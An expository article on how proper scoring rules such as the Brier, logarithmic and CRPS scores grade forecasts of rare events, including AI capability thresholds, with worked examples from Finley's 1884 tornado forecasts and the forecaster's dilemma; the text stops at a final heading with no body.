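# Scoring forecasts of rare and dangerous AI capabilities

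## How forecasts are scored and what counts as hedging

Forecast scoring is the practice of grading predictions against what later happened. Meteorologists, who call it forecast verification, worked out much of the theory, helped by being able to check their forecasts, usually the next day. Forecasting platforms now use the same scores for questions about artificial intelligence, including when AI systems will become able to do serious harm. These questions are harder to score than questions about rain because the events are rare, some may never happen, and a forecast that is too low could do far more harm than one that is too high.

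Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 2% chance that an AI system will cross a stated danger threshold this year. Nobody can inspect her belief, so the organisers can only choose the penalty her forecast will receive when the year ends. They need a penalty that makes 2% her best answer.

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer or regulator commits to act. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds. A system with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new ones. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. Anthropic's original policy was similar, pairing capability levels with required safeguards, according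 to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic substantially revised the policy in February 2026.

Whether a system has crossed such a threshold can depend on wording. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. "Cannot rule out" is a weaker finding than "has reached", so whoever writes a forecast question has to specify in advance which of them counts as a Yes.

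A forecaster might arrive at the 2% by starting from the base rate, the share of comparable cases in which the event happens. If 2 in 100 comparable systems have crossed a similar threshold and she knows nothing else, 2% is the sensible forecast. But there are few past cases for AI thresholds, and people can reasonably disagree about which are comparable.

### Hedging and honest uncertainty

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a penalty to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Before then, the forecaster can only calculate her expected penalty, which is the average of the possible penalties weighted by her own probabilities. The rule is proper if reporting her true belief gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, credit the word "proper"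 to Winkler and Murphy in 1968, though the idea is older.

Hedging means reporting a probability different from one's belief because the score or prize rewards it. *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (2019), on the scoring of influenza forecasting competitions, gives the statistical reason for taking hedging seriously. A forecaster uses her beliefs to calculate expected scores, but she can submit a forecast that differs from those beliefs if its expected score is better. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau had already complained about this in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), describing forecasters "playing the system", since it is often easier to analyse the scoring formula than the weather.

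In everyday English, hedging also means declining to commit oneself, which causes confusion here. A forecaster who believes 2% but reports 10% because the organisers penalise misses more harshly than false alarms is hedging, even though 10% may look more responsible. Reporting 50% is not hedging if the forecaster really has no idea.

Specialists disagree about what "hedging" means. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, point out that under the classical definition, a forecaster who says flatly that an event will happen, without being certain, is already hedging. Other authors apply the term after the outcomes are known, when an evaluator checks whether relabelling some of the forecasts would have improved the average score. Taggart and Loveday would rather drop the word and talk about proper scoring rules. For probability forecasts,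 though, the classical definition is clear enough to use, and it concerns what the forecaster does before she knows the outcome.

### The Brier score, and why it is proper

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Write q for the reported probability, and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (q − y)²

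Now let p be the forecaster's true belief. She expects to pay (1 − q)² with probability p, and q² with probability 1 − p. Multiplying out gives

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

A forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports q expects a Brier score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term reflects how uncertain the event is to her, and her choice of q doesn't affect it. The second is the expected extra penalty for reporting q while believing p. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

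The same algebra applies to forecasters who stay close to the base rate. Brier's paper gives an example of ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. (His version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2; the figures here are half of his.) A forecaster who cannot tell wet occasions from dry ones does best by saying 30% every time, for an average penalty of 0.21. Saying 20% every time raises the penalty to 0.22, an increase of (0.3 − 0.2)². The actual forecasts, which partly separated wet occasions from dry ones, had an average penalty of about 0.095.

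A forecaster with no other information should report the base rate. A proper score penalises her for doing so only if she knows more and leaves it out of her forecast. Suppose 100 AI systems have an overall base rate of 2%, and a preliminary test picks out 10 with an 11% chance of crossing the threshold and leaves 90 with a 1% chance. A forecaster who uses the test results expects an average Brier score of 0.0187, while one who has seen them but still reports 2% for every system expects 0.0196. A third forecaster who never saw the results also expects 0.0196 from reporting 2%, but her report is honest because she has no better estimate to give.

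### A score that pays for dishonesty

It may seem fussy to square the error. The linear score uses the plain distance |q − y|, which is easier to explain and looks just as fair. Its expected value is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p)

For any belief p below one half, the factor (1 − 2p) is positive, so the expected penalty falls as q falls and is lowest at q = 0. The forecaster who believes the probability is 2% expects a penalty of 0.0392 if she reports 2%, and 0.02 if she reports 0. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) show more generally, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, that forecasters minimize their expected penalty under this score by moving every forecast to 0 or 1, except when their belief is exactly one half, where all reports have the same expected penalty.

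The forecasting platform Metaculus uses the example of a fair die in its *Scores FAQ*. Forecasters predict whether the die will land on six, and their naive score is the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The linear score expresses this as a penalty, equal to one minus that probability. The honest forecast of one in six has an expected penalty of about 0.28, while a forecast of 5% has an expected penalty of 0.20. Forecasters who know the die is fair can therefore expect a better score if they report a probability that they know is too low.

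The organisers could try to correct for the hedging while keeping the linear score. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, study a general way to do this, in which the evaluator replaces each report with the one that would give the best expected score to someone who believed the original, and scores that instead. For the linear score, this turns every probability below one half into 0 and every probability above it into 1. The result is the zero-one score, which gives a penalty of 1 if the forecast was on the wrong side of 50% and 0 otherwise. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that this score is proper but not strictly proper, because it does not distinguish between forecasts on the same side of 50%. Someone who believes 2% can report 2% or 40% and expect the same penalty. This makes the score close to useless for rare dangers, since nearly all the interesting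 disagreement is below 50%.

### The logarithmic score and the CRPS

The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

logarithmic score = −ln q if the event happens, and −ln(1 − q) if it does not

It too is strictly proper. The expected extra penalty for reporting q while believing p is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, identify as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The large difference from the Brier score is at the extremes. A forecaster who says 0% and sees the event happen pays 1 under the Brier score and an infinite amount under the logarithmic one.

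Many questions about AI ask for a quantity, such as the mark a system will reach on a test of dangerous skills. The forecaster then submits a whole distribution. The logarithmic score still works, with the probability density at the observed value in place of q. The other common choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be at most x, and y is the value that occurs, then

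CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. For each x, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the yes/no question "will the quantity be at most x?", and the CRPS adds these up over every possible x. (Weighted versions let organisers stress chosen thresholds.) Take a forecaster who gives a 50% chance each to marks of 40 and 60. If the system scores 50, her forecast is off by one half at every threshold from 40 to 60, and the CRPS is 20 × 0.25 = 5 marks. Had she named 40 with certainty, it would have been 10, the ordinary absolute error. Honesty is optimal for the same reason as before: the extra penalty at each threshold is a squared difference between report and belief.

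Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, tested these scores on forecasters whose correct ranking was known beforehand. They simulated 10,000 product failure times, each the sum of three random parts. One forecaster knew only the overall distribution, the equivalent of a base rate. Another also knew the first part, and a third knew the first two. Their average CRPS improved with knowledge, from 1.374 to 0.949 to 0.495 months. A fourth forecaster knew as much as the third but consistently underestimated the last part. The CRPS and the logarithmic score both ranked her below the third, but an improper linear score based on the density at the observed time ranked her first. This is worse than an incentive problem, because the wrong ranking arose even though all the forecasters followed fixed rules and none was gaming the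 score.

### What it costs to misreport 2%

The table gives the change in expected penalty when a forecaster believes the probability is 2% but reports a different one. A negative number means that misreporting lowers the expected penalty.

| Reported probability | Linear | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.0192 | 0.0004 | infinite |
| 1% | −0.0096 | 0.0001 | 0.004 |
| 2% (her belief) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
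| 5% | 0.0288 | 0.0009 | 0.012 |
| 10% | 0.0768 | 0.0064 | 0.051 |
| 50% | 0.4608 | 0.2304 | 0.595 |

Both proper scores give a forecaster who believes the probability is 2% her best expected score when she reports 2%. But the Brier penalty for small departures from that belief is tiny. On a scale from 0 to 1, reporting 10% adds only 0.0064 to her expected penalty, and reporting 1% adds 0.0001. A forecaster with any outside reason to shade her answer, such as not wanting to look alarmist, would hardly notice the difference.

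The Brier column also shows a smaller penalty for calling the event impossible than for giving it a 5% chance, because 0 is closer to 0.02 than 0.05 is. That may be fine for a weather forecast, but for a catastrophe most people would think "impossible" the more serious mistake, and the logarithmic score does penalize it more. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argued more generally that the score gives counterintuitive results in simple cases.

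A theorem of Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery present, explains the difference between the Brier and logarithmic scores. Under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes/no event is a weighted sum of losses from simple decisions, each made by a user who acts only when the forecast exceeds that user's threshold. Misreporting 2% as 10% harms only the users whose thresholds lie between those values. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so this narrow band contributes little to the score. The logarithmic score weights a threshold c in proportion to 1/(c(1 − c)), which is nearly 13 times as large at 2% as at 50%.

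Infinite penalties are awkward in a competition, so platforms limit them. Metaculus accepts yes/no forecasts only between 0.1% and 99.9%. Our forecaster could then go no lower than 0.1% and would lose about 0.041 in expected score by doing so, which is still a real deterrent. The drawback is that someone who believes the chance is 1 in 10,000 cannot report that forecast.

Organisers can also make the Brier penalties look bigger by dividing them by the expected penalty of a base-rate forecast. At a base rate of 2%, that expected penalty is 0.0196, so the 0.0064 becomes about a third. If the organisers fix the 2% in advance, the division changes the units but not the incentives. If they calculate the base rate from the outcomes of the same questions, the score is no longer proper, except in the limit of very many questions, as Jolliffe and Stephenson note. They would also be dividing by zero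 whenever every question resolves No, which happens about 82% of the time with ten independent questions that each have a 2% chance of resolving Yes.

In those same 82% of cases, a rival who always forecasts 0% gets a better Brier score than the honest forecaster. A proper scoring rule gives honest forecasters the lowest expected penalty, but not necessarily the best chance of coming first, so prizes can reintroduce a reason to hedge.

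An honest forecaster should score better than others over enough questions, but that can take thousands. Suppose every question has a true 2% chance, the outcomes are independent, and the honest forecaster always says 2%. For the expected gap in Brier score to reach twice its standard error, she needs about 50 questions against someone who always says 10%, and about 3,100 against someone who always says 1%. With the logarithmic score, she needs about 86 and 2,500. The logarithmic score helps less than its larger penalties suggest because those penalties also vary more from question to question. All these figures are rough, especially the small ones, since 50 such questions would produce only one event on average.

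## Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884: scoring an event that almost never happens

In the spring of 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued tornado forecasts twice a day for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Each one stated whether conditions in a district were "favorable" or "unfavorable" for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. When Finley checked the results, he treated "favorable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavorable" as a forecast of none. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the three months into one table:

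| | Tornado seen | No tornado seen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported that 2,708 of his 2,803 forecasts, or 96.6%, were correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

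If Finley had withdrawn all 100 of his tornado forecasts, he would have lost 28 correct answers and gained 72. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, calculates that if Finley had tossed a coin after each tornado forecast and kept only about half of them, his percentage correct would have risen to 97.4%, even though the coin tosses were unrelated to tornadoes. Jolliffe, in *Playing the score*, gives a general rule that random switching can't improve the percentage correct if hits outnumber false alarms and correct negatives outnumber misses. Finley's forecasts didn't meet this condition because he had far more false alarms than hits.

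Some of those false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported. Finley warned that his 800 or so reporting stations were too few to cover the districts.

### Three replacements for the percentage correct

Write a for hits, b for false alarms, c for misses, d for correct negatives and n for the total. Gilbert's first idea was to leave out the correct negatives, since they were so easy to get:

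a/(a + b + c) = 28/123 = 0.228

He then corrected for hits that would occur by chance. A forecaster who scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions would expect 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 hits. Subtracting these from both the numerator and the denominator gives 26.2/121.2 = 0.216. Weather services still use both measures, now called the "threat score" and the "equitable threat score".

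The philosopher C. S. Peirce imagined a table produced by two people, one infallible and the other guessing at random, and asked what share of the forecasts the infallible one must have made. The answer is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate:

a/(a + c) − b/(b + d) = 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523

So Finley's table looks like the work of an oracle who made 52% of the forecasts and a guesser who made the rest.

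The Heidke score starts from the percentage correct and asks how much of the possible improvement over chance the forecaster achieved. Random forecasts with Finley's totals would have been right about 2,655.6 times, so his score is

(2,708 − 2,655.6)/(2,803 − 2,655.6) = 0.355

M. H. Doolittle had worked this out in 1888, almost 40 years before Heidke. But he considered percentages of correct forecasts worthless, and said that removing the element of chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

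"Never a tornado" scores zero on all of these replacements, which is an improvement. Finley's forecasts score 0.216, 0.523 or 0.355 after the allowance for chance, and choosing between those scores means deciding how heavily to penalize false alarms. In Peirce's formula a hit adds 1/51 and a false alarm subtracts 1/2,752, so one hit offsets about 54 false alarms. Gilbert's formula penalizes false alarms much more heavily.

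Finley's forecasts had some skill. Stephenson estimates a standard error of 0.069 for their Peirce score of 0.523, which is therefore well above zero. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the hit rate, which is based on only 51 tornado occasions, so thousands more days without tornadoes would hardly have reduced it. The estimate also assumes that the forecasts are independent, but tornadoes tend to come in outbreaks, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

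### Why the measures shrink as events get rarer

Suppose a weather service keeps raising the amount of rain that counts as an event, which lowers the base rate p. If it issues as many warnings as there are events, but at random, its hit rate (the share of events that had a warning) is p, so a tenfold drop in the base rate also cuts the hit rate tenfold. Real forecasts do better than this, but their hit rate usually falls too.

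In *The extreme dependency score*, Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008) studied how the hit rate declines as events become rarer, using 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. For each rainfall threshold, they set the cut-off for a warning so that warnings were as common as events. The hit rate of the Met Office forecasts fell roughly in proportion to p^0.21, where p is the base rate. For "persistence" forecasts, which repeat the rainfall of the previous six hours, the exponent was 0.48. A tenfold drop in the base rate therefore reduced the Met Office's hit rate to about 62% of its earlier value, and that of the persistence forecasts to about 33%.

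The next table takes an idealised system whose hit rate is exactly p^0.21 and which issues as many warnings as there are events.

| Base rate | Percentage correct | Gilbert (no allowance for chance) | Peirce and Heidke | Extreme dependency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.3% | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 1% | 98.8% | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| 0.01% | 99.98% | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

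As the event becomes rarer, the percentage correct approaches 100% and the other measures approach zero for almost any forecasting system, good or bad. Someone who looked only at the percentage correct would conclude that the system gets better at forecasting rarer events, and someone who looked at Gilbert's measure would conclude that it gets worse.

The last column is the measure that Stephenson and colleagues proposed instead. If H is the hit rate, then

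extreme dependency score = 2 ln p / ln(pH) − 1

The score depends on how slowly the hit rate falls as events become rarer. Random forecasts with the right number of warnings score 0 and perfect forecasts score 1. At Eskdalemuir, the Met Office forecasts settled at about 0.65 and the persistence forecasts at about 0.35. The score can therefore be used to compare systems on events so rare that the older measures give them all nearly the same value. But forecasts can become less useful while their score holds steady. In the bottom row of the table, the system misses 86% of the events and still scores 0.65.

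### How extra warnings raise the score

That formula leaves out false alarms, so a forecaster who warns every day has a hit rate of 1 and a perfect extreme dependency score of 1. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, showed that the measure is very open to hedging, although Stephenson and colleagues had thought it less so than the older ones. An extra warning raises the expected score whenever the forecaster gives the event a probability above zero.

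Every yes/no measure has a probability threshold above which issuing a warning improves the forecaster's expected score. In a large sample, this threshold is 50% for the percentage correct, the base rate for the Peirce score and zero for the extreme dependency score. If the organisers tell forecasters to warn only above 10% but use the Peirce score for a 2% event, a forecaster who believes the probability is 3% can improve her expected score by warning anyway. Jolliffe (2008), in *The impenetrable hedge*, says it is generally accepted that a score is undesirable if hedging can improve it, and the extreme dependency score fails by that standard.

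None of these levels has to match the probability at which a warning is worth giving. In 1890 a writer named Nichols argued that a tornado warning could be wise at a probability too low to justify an ordinary weather forecast. Modern tornado warnings also outnumber tornadoes, which may be reasonable. The problem arises when the scoring formula determines the threshold for warning without anyone having chosen it.

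Ferro and Stephenson proposed two replacements. The extremal dependence index puts the false-alarm rate F in place of the base rate:

extremal dependence index = (ln F − ln H)/(ln F + ln H)

The symmetric version adds terms in 1 − F and 1 − H, so swapping the labels "event" and "non-event" leaves it unchanged. A false alarm now lowers the score. To see by how much, suppose Finley had issued 300 more tornado forecasts on occasions when he correctly put the chance at only 3%. He would have gained 9 hits and 291 false alarms. The middle column of figures below is for Stephenson's coin-tossing version, which leaves 14 hits and 37 false alarms.

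| Measure | Finley's forecasts | Half withdrawn by coin toss | 300 weak warnings added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 96.6% | 97.4% | 86.6% |
| Gilbert, allowing for chance | 0.216 | 0.150 | 0.073 |
| Heidke | 0.355 | 0.261 | 0.136 |
| Peirce | 0.523 | 0.261 | 0.594 |
| Extreme dependency score | 0.740 | 0.512 | 0.852 |
| Extremal dependence index | 0.717 | 0.538 | 0.726 |
| Symmetric version | 0.753 | 0.560 | 0.755 |

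The weak warnings raise the Peirce score and the extreme dependency score a good deal but the two newer indices only slightly, which is a real improvement. However, the extremal dependence index also reaches 1 whenever there are no misses, however many false alarms there are. Ferro and Stephenson describe their indices as harder to hedge, which seems right, and they advise using them only after adjusting the forecasts so that warnings are as common as events. That adjustment requires an underlying number, such as a forecast rainfall total, and Finley left only yes-or-no forecasts.

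A yes/no forecast can't express a 3% probability. Stephenson and colleagues concluded that forecasters of rare events should ideally issue probabilities. Scoring these with a proper score removes the reason to over-warn, but the scores still shrink as events get rarer. Ferro (2017), in *Ensemble verification and extreme events*, points out that the average Brier score of a base-rate forecast, p(1 − p), goes to zero as the base rate p does, so it can take a lot of data to separate good forecasts from bad ones.

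### How many questions it takes to tell 3% from 1%

Two forecasters answer a set of independent questions, each with a true 3% chance of resolving Yes. The honest forecaster says 3% every time, and her rival says 1%. On each question, the rival's penalty minus the honest forecaster's is positive when the honest forecaster scores better.

With the logarithmic score the gap is ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.0986 if the event happens and ln(0.97/0.99) = −0.0204 if it doesn't. The expected gap is

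0.03 × 1.0986 − 0.97 × 0.0204 = 0.01316

The gap takes only two values, so its standard deviation is the distance between them times √(0.03 × 0.97), which is 1.1190 × 0.1706 = 0.1909. After n questions the average gap has a standard error of 0.1909/√n. Setting the expected gap equal to 1.645 standard errors, the usual bar for a one-sided test at the 5% level, gives

n = (1.645 × 0.1909/0.01316)² ≈ 570

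The same steps work for the Brier score.

| | Logarithmic | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| Gap if the event happens | 1.0986 | 0.0392 |
| Gap if it doesn't | −0.0204 | −0.0008 |
| Expected gap | 0.01316 | 0.00040 |
| Standard deviation | 0.1909 | 0.00682 |
| Questions needed | about 570 | about 790 |
| Events expected among them | 17 | 24 |

These numbers are somewhat optimistic. With 570 questions, the average gap reaches the threshold, so the honest forecaster still falls short about half the time. For an 80% chance of reaching it, she needs roughly 1,300 questions with the logarithmic score or 1,800 with the Brier score.

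The questions also have to be independent, and questions about AI often won't be. One unexpectedly capable model could cross several danger thresholds in the same month. Fifty questions that all depend on the same model may provide little more information than a single question.

The logarithmic score needs fewer questions because chance is less likely to put the honest forecaster behind. Each forecaster gives the same probability on every question, so their ranking depends only on the share of questions that resolve Yes. The honest forecaster leads under the Brier score once that share passes 2%, halfway between the two forecasts, and under the logarithmic score once it passes 1.8%. The true rate is 3%, which is further from 1.8% than from 2%.

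The advantage reverses when the rival's forecasts are too high. If the rival says 9% instead of 1%, exposing the error takes about 90 questions with the Brier score and about 130 with the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is therefore better than the Brier score at exposing forecasters who understate a rare danger, but worse at exposing those who exaggerate it.

### The lead that low forecasts hold until something happens

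As long as the event doesn't happen, the rival who says 1% scores better than the honest forecaster. Under the logarithmic score, his penalty is 0.010 per question and the honest forecaster's is 0.030. The Brier score ranks them the same way, because the lower probability always gets the smaller penalty when the event doesn't happen.

The first event usually puts the honest forecaster ahead of her rival. Under the logarithmic score, she gains 1.10 on the rival when it occurs, which makes up for her losses on 53 questions without an event. There is about a 19% chance that the first event comes after more than 53 such questions and leaves her still behind. Under the Brier score, one event makes up for 49 such questions.

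The Brier and logarithmic scores differ sharply when an event happens after a forecaster gave it a probability of zero. Under the Brier score, the penalty is only 0.06 more than for a forecast of 3%, so a forecaster who always says 0% still beats one who always says 3% if the event didn't happen on 66 earlier questions. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is infinite, and the forecaster's average stays infinite however good the later forecasts are.

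With a floor of 0.1%, like the one Metaculus uses, his penalty is 6.9, while the honest forecaster's is 3.5. To stay ahead, he would have needed 116 earlier questions on which the event didn't happen.

### Logarithmic or Brier for rare events?

Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, argues that evaluators should always include the logarithmic score, partly because it is "local", meaning that it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For forecasts of a quantity, it is essentially the only proper score that is local. The CRPS, by contrast, can give the better score to a forecast that assigned the observed value no probability, if that value lies near the forecast's median. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, prove that even with a weighted CRPS, a forecast with the wrong tail can get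 almost as good an expected score as the true one. But on a yes/no question, locality is no reason to choose the logarithmic score over the Brier score, because the probability given to what happened fixes the whole forecast and so both scores are local.

Du's other argument, that differences in logarithmic score have a direct meaning, does carry over. If one forecaster's total is lower than another's by ln 20, about 3, then she gave the whole sequence of outcomes 20 times as much probability as he did. A Brier difference of 0.0004 has no comparable meaning. In the example of 3% against 1%, the honest forecaster reaches a lead of ln 20 after about 230 questions on average, with 7 events among them. This is far fewer than 570 because it is only a test of which of the two sets of forecasts fits the record better. The 570 questions are needed to test whether her lead could be luck if the true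 rate were something else, such as 1.8%, where the two forecasters would do equally well.

Critics of the logarithmic score object that one question can outweigh all the others. That may be fair if the forecaster dismissed a catastrophe that then happened, but it is less fair if she made a typing error or the organisers wrongly ruled that the event had happened. A careful forecaster would then have to allow for a wrong ruling as well as for the event itself, and if the event is rare enough, a wrong ruling may be more likely.

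A forecaster with a sound method can also receive an infinite penalty. Suppose she runs 50 simulations of an event that has a 1% chance and reports the share in which it happens. Even if her model is exactly right, there is a 61% chance that the event happens in none of the 50 and she reports zero. She could add one imaginary Yes and one imaginary No to the count, but then 0 out of 50 becomes 1 out of 52, or 1.9%, which is nearly double the true chance.

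The Brier score doesn't handle this case well either. Ferro shows that with 50 simulations per forecast and an event that happens 1% of the time, a model that never produces the event gets the best long-run Brier score. The share of simulations that produce the event varies randomly from one forecast to the next, and the score penalizes that variation. His corrected version subtracts an estimate of the penalty.

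For rare dangers, the logarithmic score with a floor on the forecast probability seems the better choice, mainly because the Brier score gives such a small penalty to a forecaster who says "impossible" and is wrong. The floor can be low, since each tenfold reduction adds only 2.3 to the largest possible penalty. Lowering it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 raises that penalty from 6.9 to 9.2.

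## The extremist forecaster: why judging only the disasters rewards false alarms

The scores in the previous sections count every question, including the many on which nothing happened. After a disaster, people tend to ignore those questions and ask who predicted it. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) argue in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that this habit can discredit the best forecasters and make reckless ones seem skilled. They write that if the audience checks forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". The dilemma is that an honest forecaster then has to choose between reporting her beliefs and looking good.

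### Three forecasters and 10,000 cases

They demonstrate this with a simulation. The quantity to predict, Y, is the sum of a signal and some noise:

Y = μ + ε, with μ ~ N(0, 1/3) and ε ~ N(0, 2/3)

Here N(a, b) is a normal distribution with mean a and variance b. The two variances add up to 1, so Y has a standard normal distribution. A well-informed forecaster can see the signal μ in advance, but nobody can predict the noise ε, which makes up two thirds of the variance. Outcomes above 1.64, the top 5%, count as extreme.

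The perfect forecaster knows μ and reports N(μ, 2/3), which is the best anyone can do. The unconditional forecaster doesn't know μ and reports N(0, 1) every time, like someone who always quotes the base rate. The extremist knows μ but adds 2.5 to it, reporting N(μ + 2.5, 2/3). He greatly exaggerates the chance of a top-5% outcome, putting it at about 80% on average.

Some of the measures below require a single number instead of a distribution. For those, each forecaster gives the middle of their distribution. Lower scores are better on every measure.

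| | Perfect | Unconditional | Extremist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All cases** | | | |
| Mean absolute error | 0.64 | 0.80 | 2.51 |
| Mean squared error | 0.67 | 0.99 | 6.96 |
| CRPS | 0.46 | 0.57 | 2.05 |
| Logarithmic score | 1.22 | 1.42 | 5.90 |
| **Top 5% of outcomes only** | | | |
| Mean absolute error | 1.35 | 2.04 | 1.16 |
| Mean squared error | 2.12 | 4.30 | 1.61 |
| CRPS | 0.96 | 1.48 | 0.79 |
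| Logarithmic score | 2.30 | 3.03 | 1.88 |

The extremist comes last on every measure, by a wide margin, when all cases are scored. On the top 5% of cases he comes first on every measure, including the CRPS and the logarithmic score, which are both proper. Both halves of the table use the same forecasts and differ only in which cases are scored.

When Y turned out to be 2, μ averaged 0.67, a third of the outcome, because only a third of the variance comes from the signal. The perfect forecaster was therefore about 1.33 too low on average. The extremist's forecasts averaged 3.17, about 1.17 too high, which is slightly closer.

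Most extreme outcomes in this simulation come from a fairly ordinary signal plus a lot of noise, so the perfect forecaster's single-number forecast is rarely extreme, even though she overlooks nothing. It exceeds 1.64 in only about 1 case in 450, although 1 outcome in 20 does. Her full distributions give extreme outcomes the right probability, but anyone who looked only at her single numbers after an extreme outcome would conclude that she almost never anticipates one.

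The extremist would do even better on the top 5% by exaggerating less. Adding a constant of about 1.4 minimizes the expected squared error on those cases, at roughly 0.28. Adding any positive constant up to about 2.75 beats adding nothing.

### Why weighting by outcome breaks a proper score

Instead of throwing cases away, an organiser might keep every question but multiply the penalty by a larger number when a disaster happens. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) showed in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* that this makes a proper score improper, and they proposed weighted scores that stay proper.

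The proof is short. Let g(y) be the density that describes the forecaster's belief, f the density she reports, S(f, y) a proper score and w(y) the weight attached to outcome y. Her expected penalty is

∫ w(y) S(f, y) g(y) dy

Write W = ∫ w(y) g(y) dy for the average weight she expects, and define a new density h(y) = w(y) g(y)/W. The expected penalty becomes

W ∫ S(f, y) h(y) dy

Her report doesn't affect W. The integral is the unweighted penalty that someone who believed h would expect from reporting f. Since S is proper, reporting h minimizes that penalty. Her best report is therefore h, which is proportional to weight times belief and differs from her belief unless the weight is the same for every outcome she thinks possible.

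For a yes/no question, suppose the penalty is multiplied by w if the event happens and by 1 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes p multiplies the event's share by w, leaves the other share at 1 − p, and rescales so that they add up to 1:

best report = wp/(wp + 1 − p)

She multiplies her odds by w. If she believes the probability is 2% and the weight is 50, her best report is 1/(1 + 0.98), or about 51%. Under a weighted Brier score, her expected penalty is 0.96 if she reports 2% and 0.49 if she reports 51%, so reporting her true belief nearly doubles it. Her best report is the same under a weighted logarithmic score.

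| Belief | Best report, weight 10 | Best report, weight 50 | Best report, weight 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 50.0% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 33.6% | 91.0% |
| 2% | 16.9% | 50.5% | 95.3% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 84.7% | 99.1% |

Some forecasters will hedge and others won't, so a reader who sees "51%" can't tell whether the forecaster hedged. If every forecaster hedged perfectly, the organisers could recover their beliefs by dividing the reported odds by 50.

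The proof also shows that organisers can safely count a question about catastrophic AI risk fifty times as heavily as one about chip prices, provided the weight applies whether the answer turns out to be Yes or No. The weight is then constant, so the honest report is still the best one. Organisers can also put weights on thresholds instead of outcomes, as Gneiting and Ranjan do.

Fitting a model to a weighted score can produce roughly the hedging that the formula predicts, without anyone intending it. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025), in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*, fitted two versions of a statistical model that corrects wind forecasts at 124 British weather stations. They fitted one with the ordinary CRPS and the other with a CRPS multiplied by a weight that rose with the observed wind speed. On new data, the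 weighted version had a 26% better CRPS in cases where the observed wind was above the 90th percentile for its location. But when they used every case to score forecasts of whether the wind would exceed that level, the weighted version had an 18% worse Brier score, because it predicted far too many strong winds.

### Leaving out the non-events

Judging forecasters only on disasters ranks them exactly as giving non-events a weight of zero would. People who do this don't usually think of it as weighting. They just have no records of the days when nothing happened.

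Suppose two forecasters answer 1,000 questions and 20 events happen. An honest forecaster says 2% every time and an alarmist says 90%. On the 20 events alone, their average Brier scores are 0.96 and 0.01. If the evaluator includes the other 980 questions but gives them a penalty of zero, the same totals are divided by 1,000 instead of 20, so both averages shrink by a factor of 50 and the alarmist stays ahead by the same ratio. If the evaluator scores the non-events properly, the honest forecaster's average is 0.0196 and the alarmist's is 0.794.

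With a weight of zero on non-events, the best report is 100% for every belief above zero. Someone who believes 0.1% and someone who believes 60% should both say the event is certain, and the forecasts carry no information at all. (Much the same happens when evaluators of "when will it happen?" forecasts drop the events that haven't happened yet.)

### When the effect is strong

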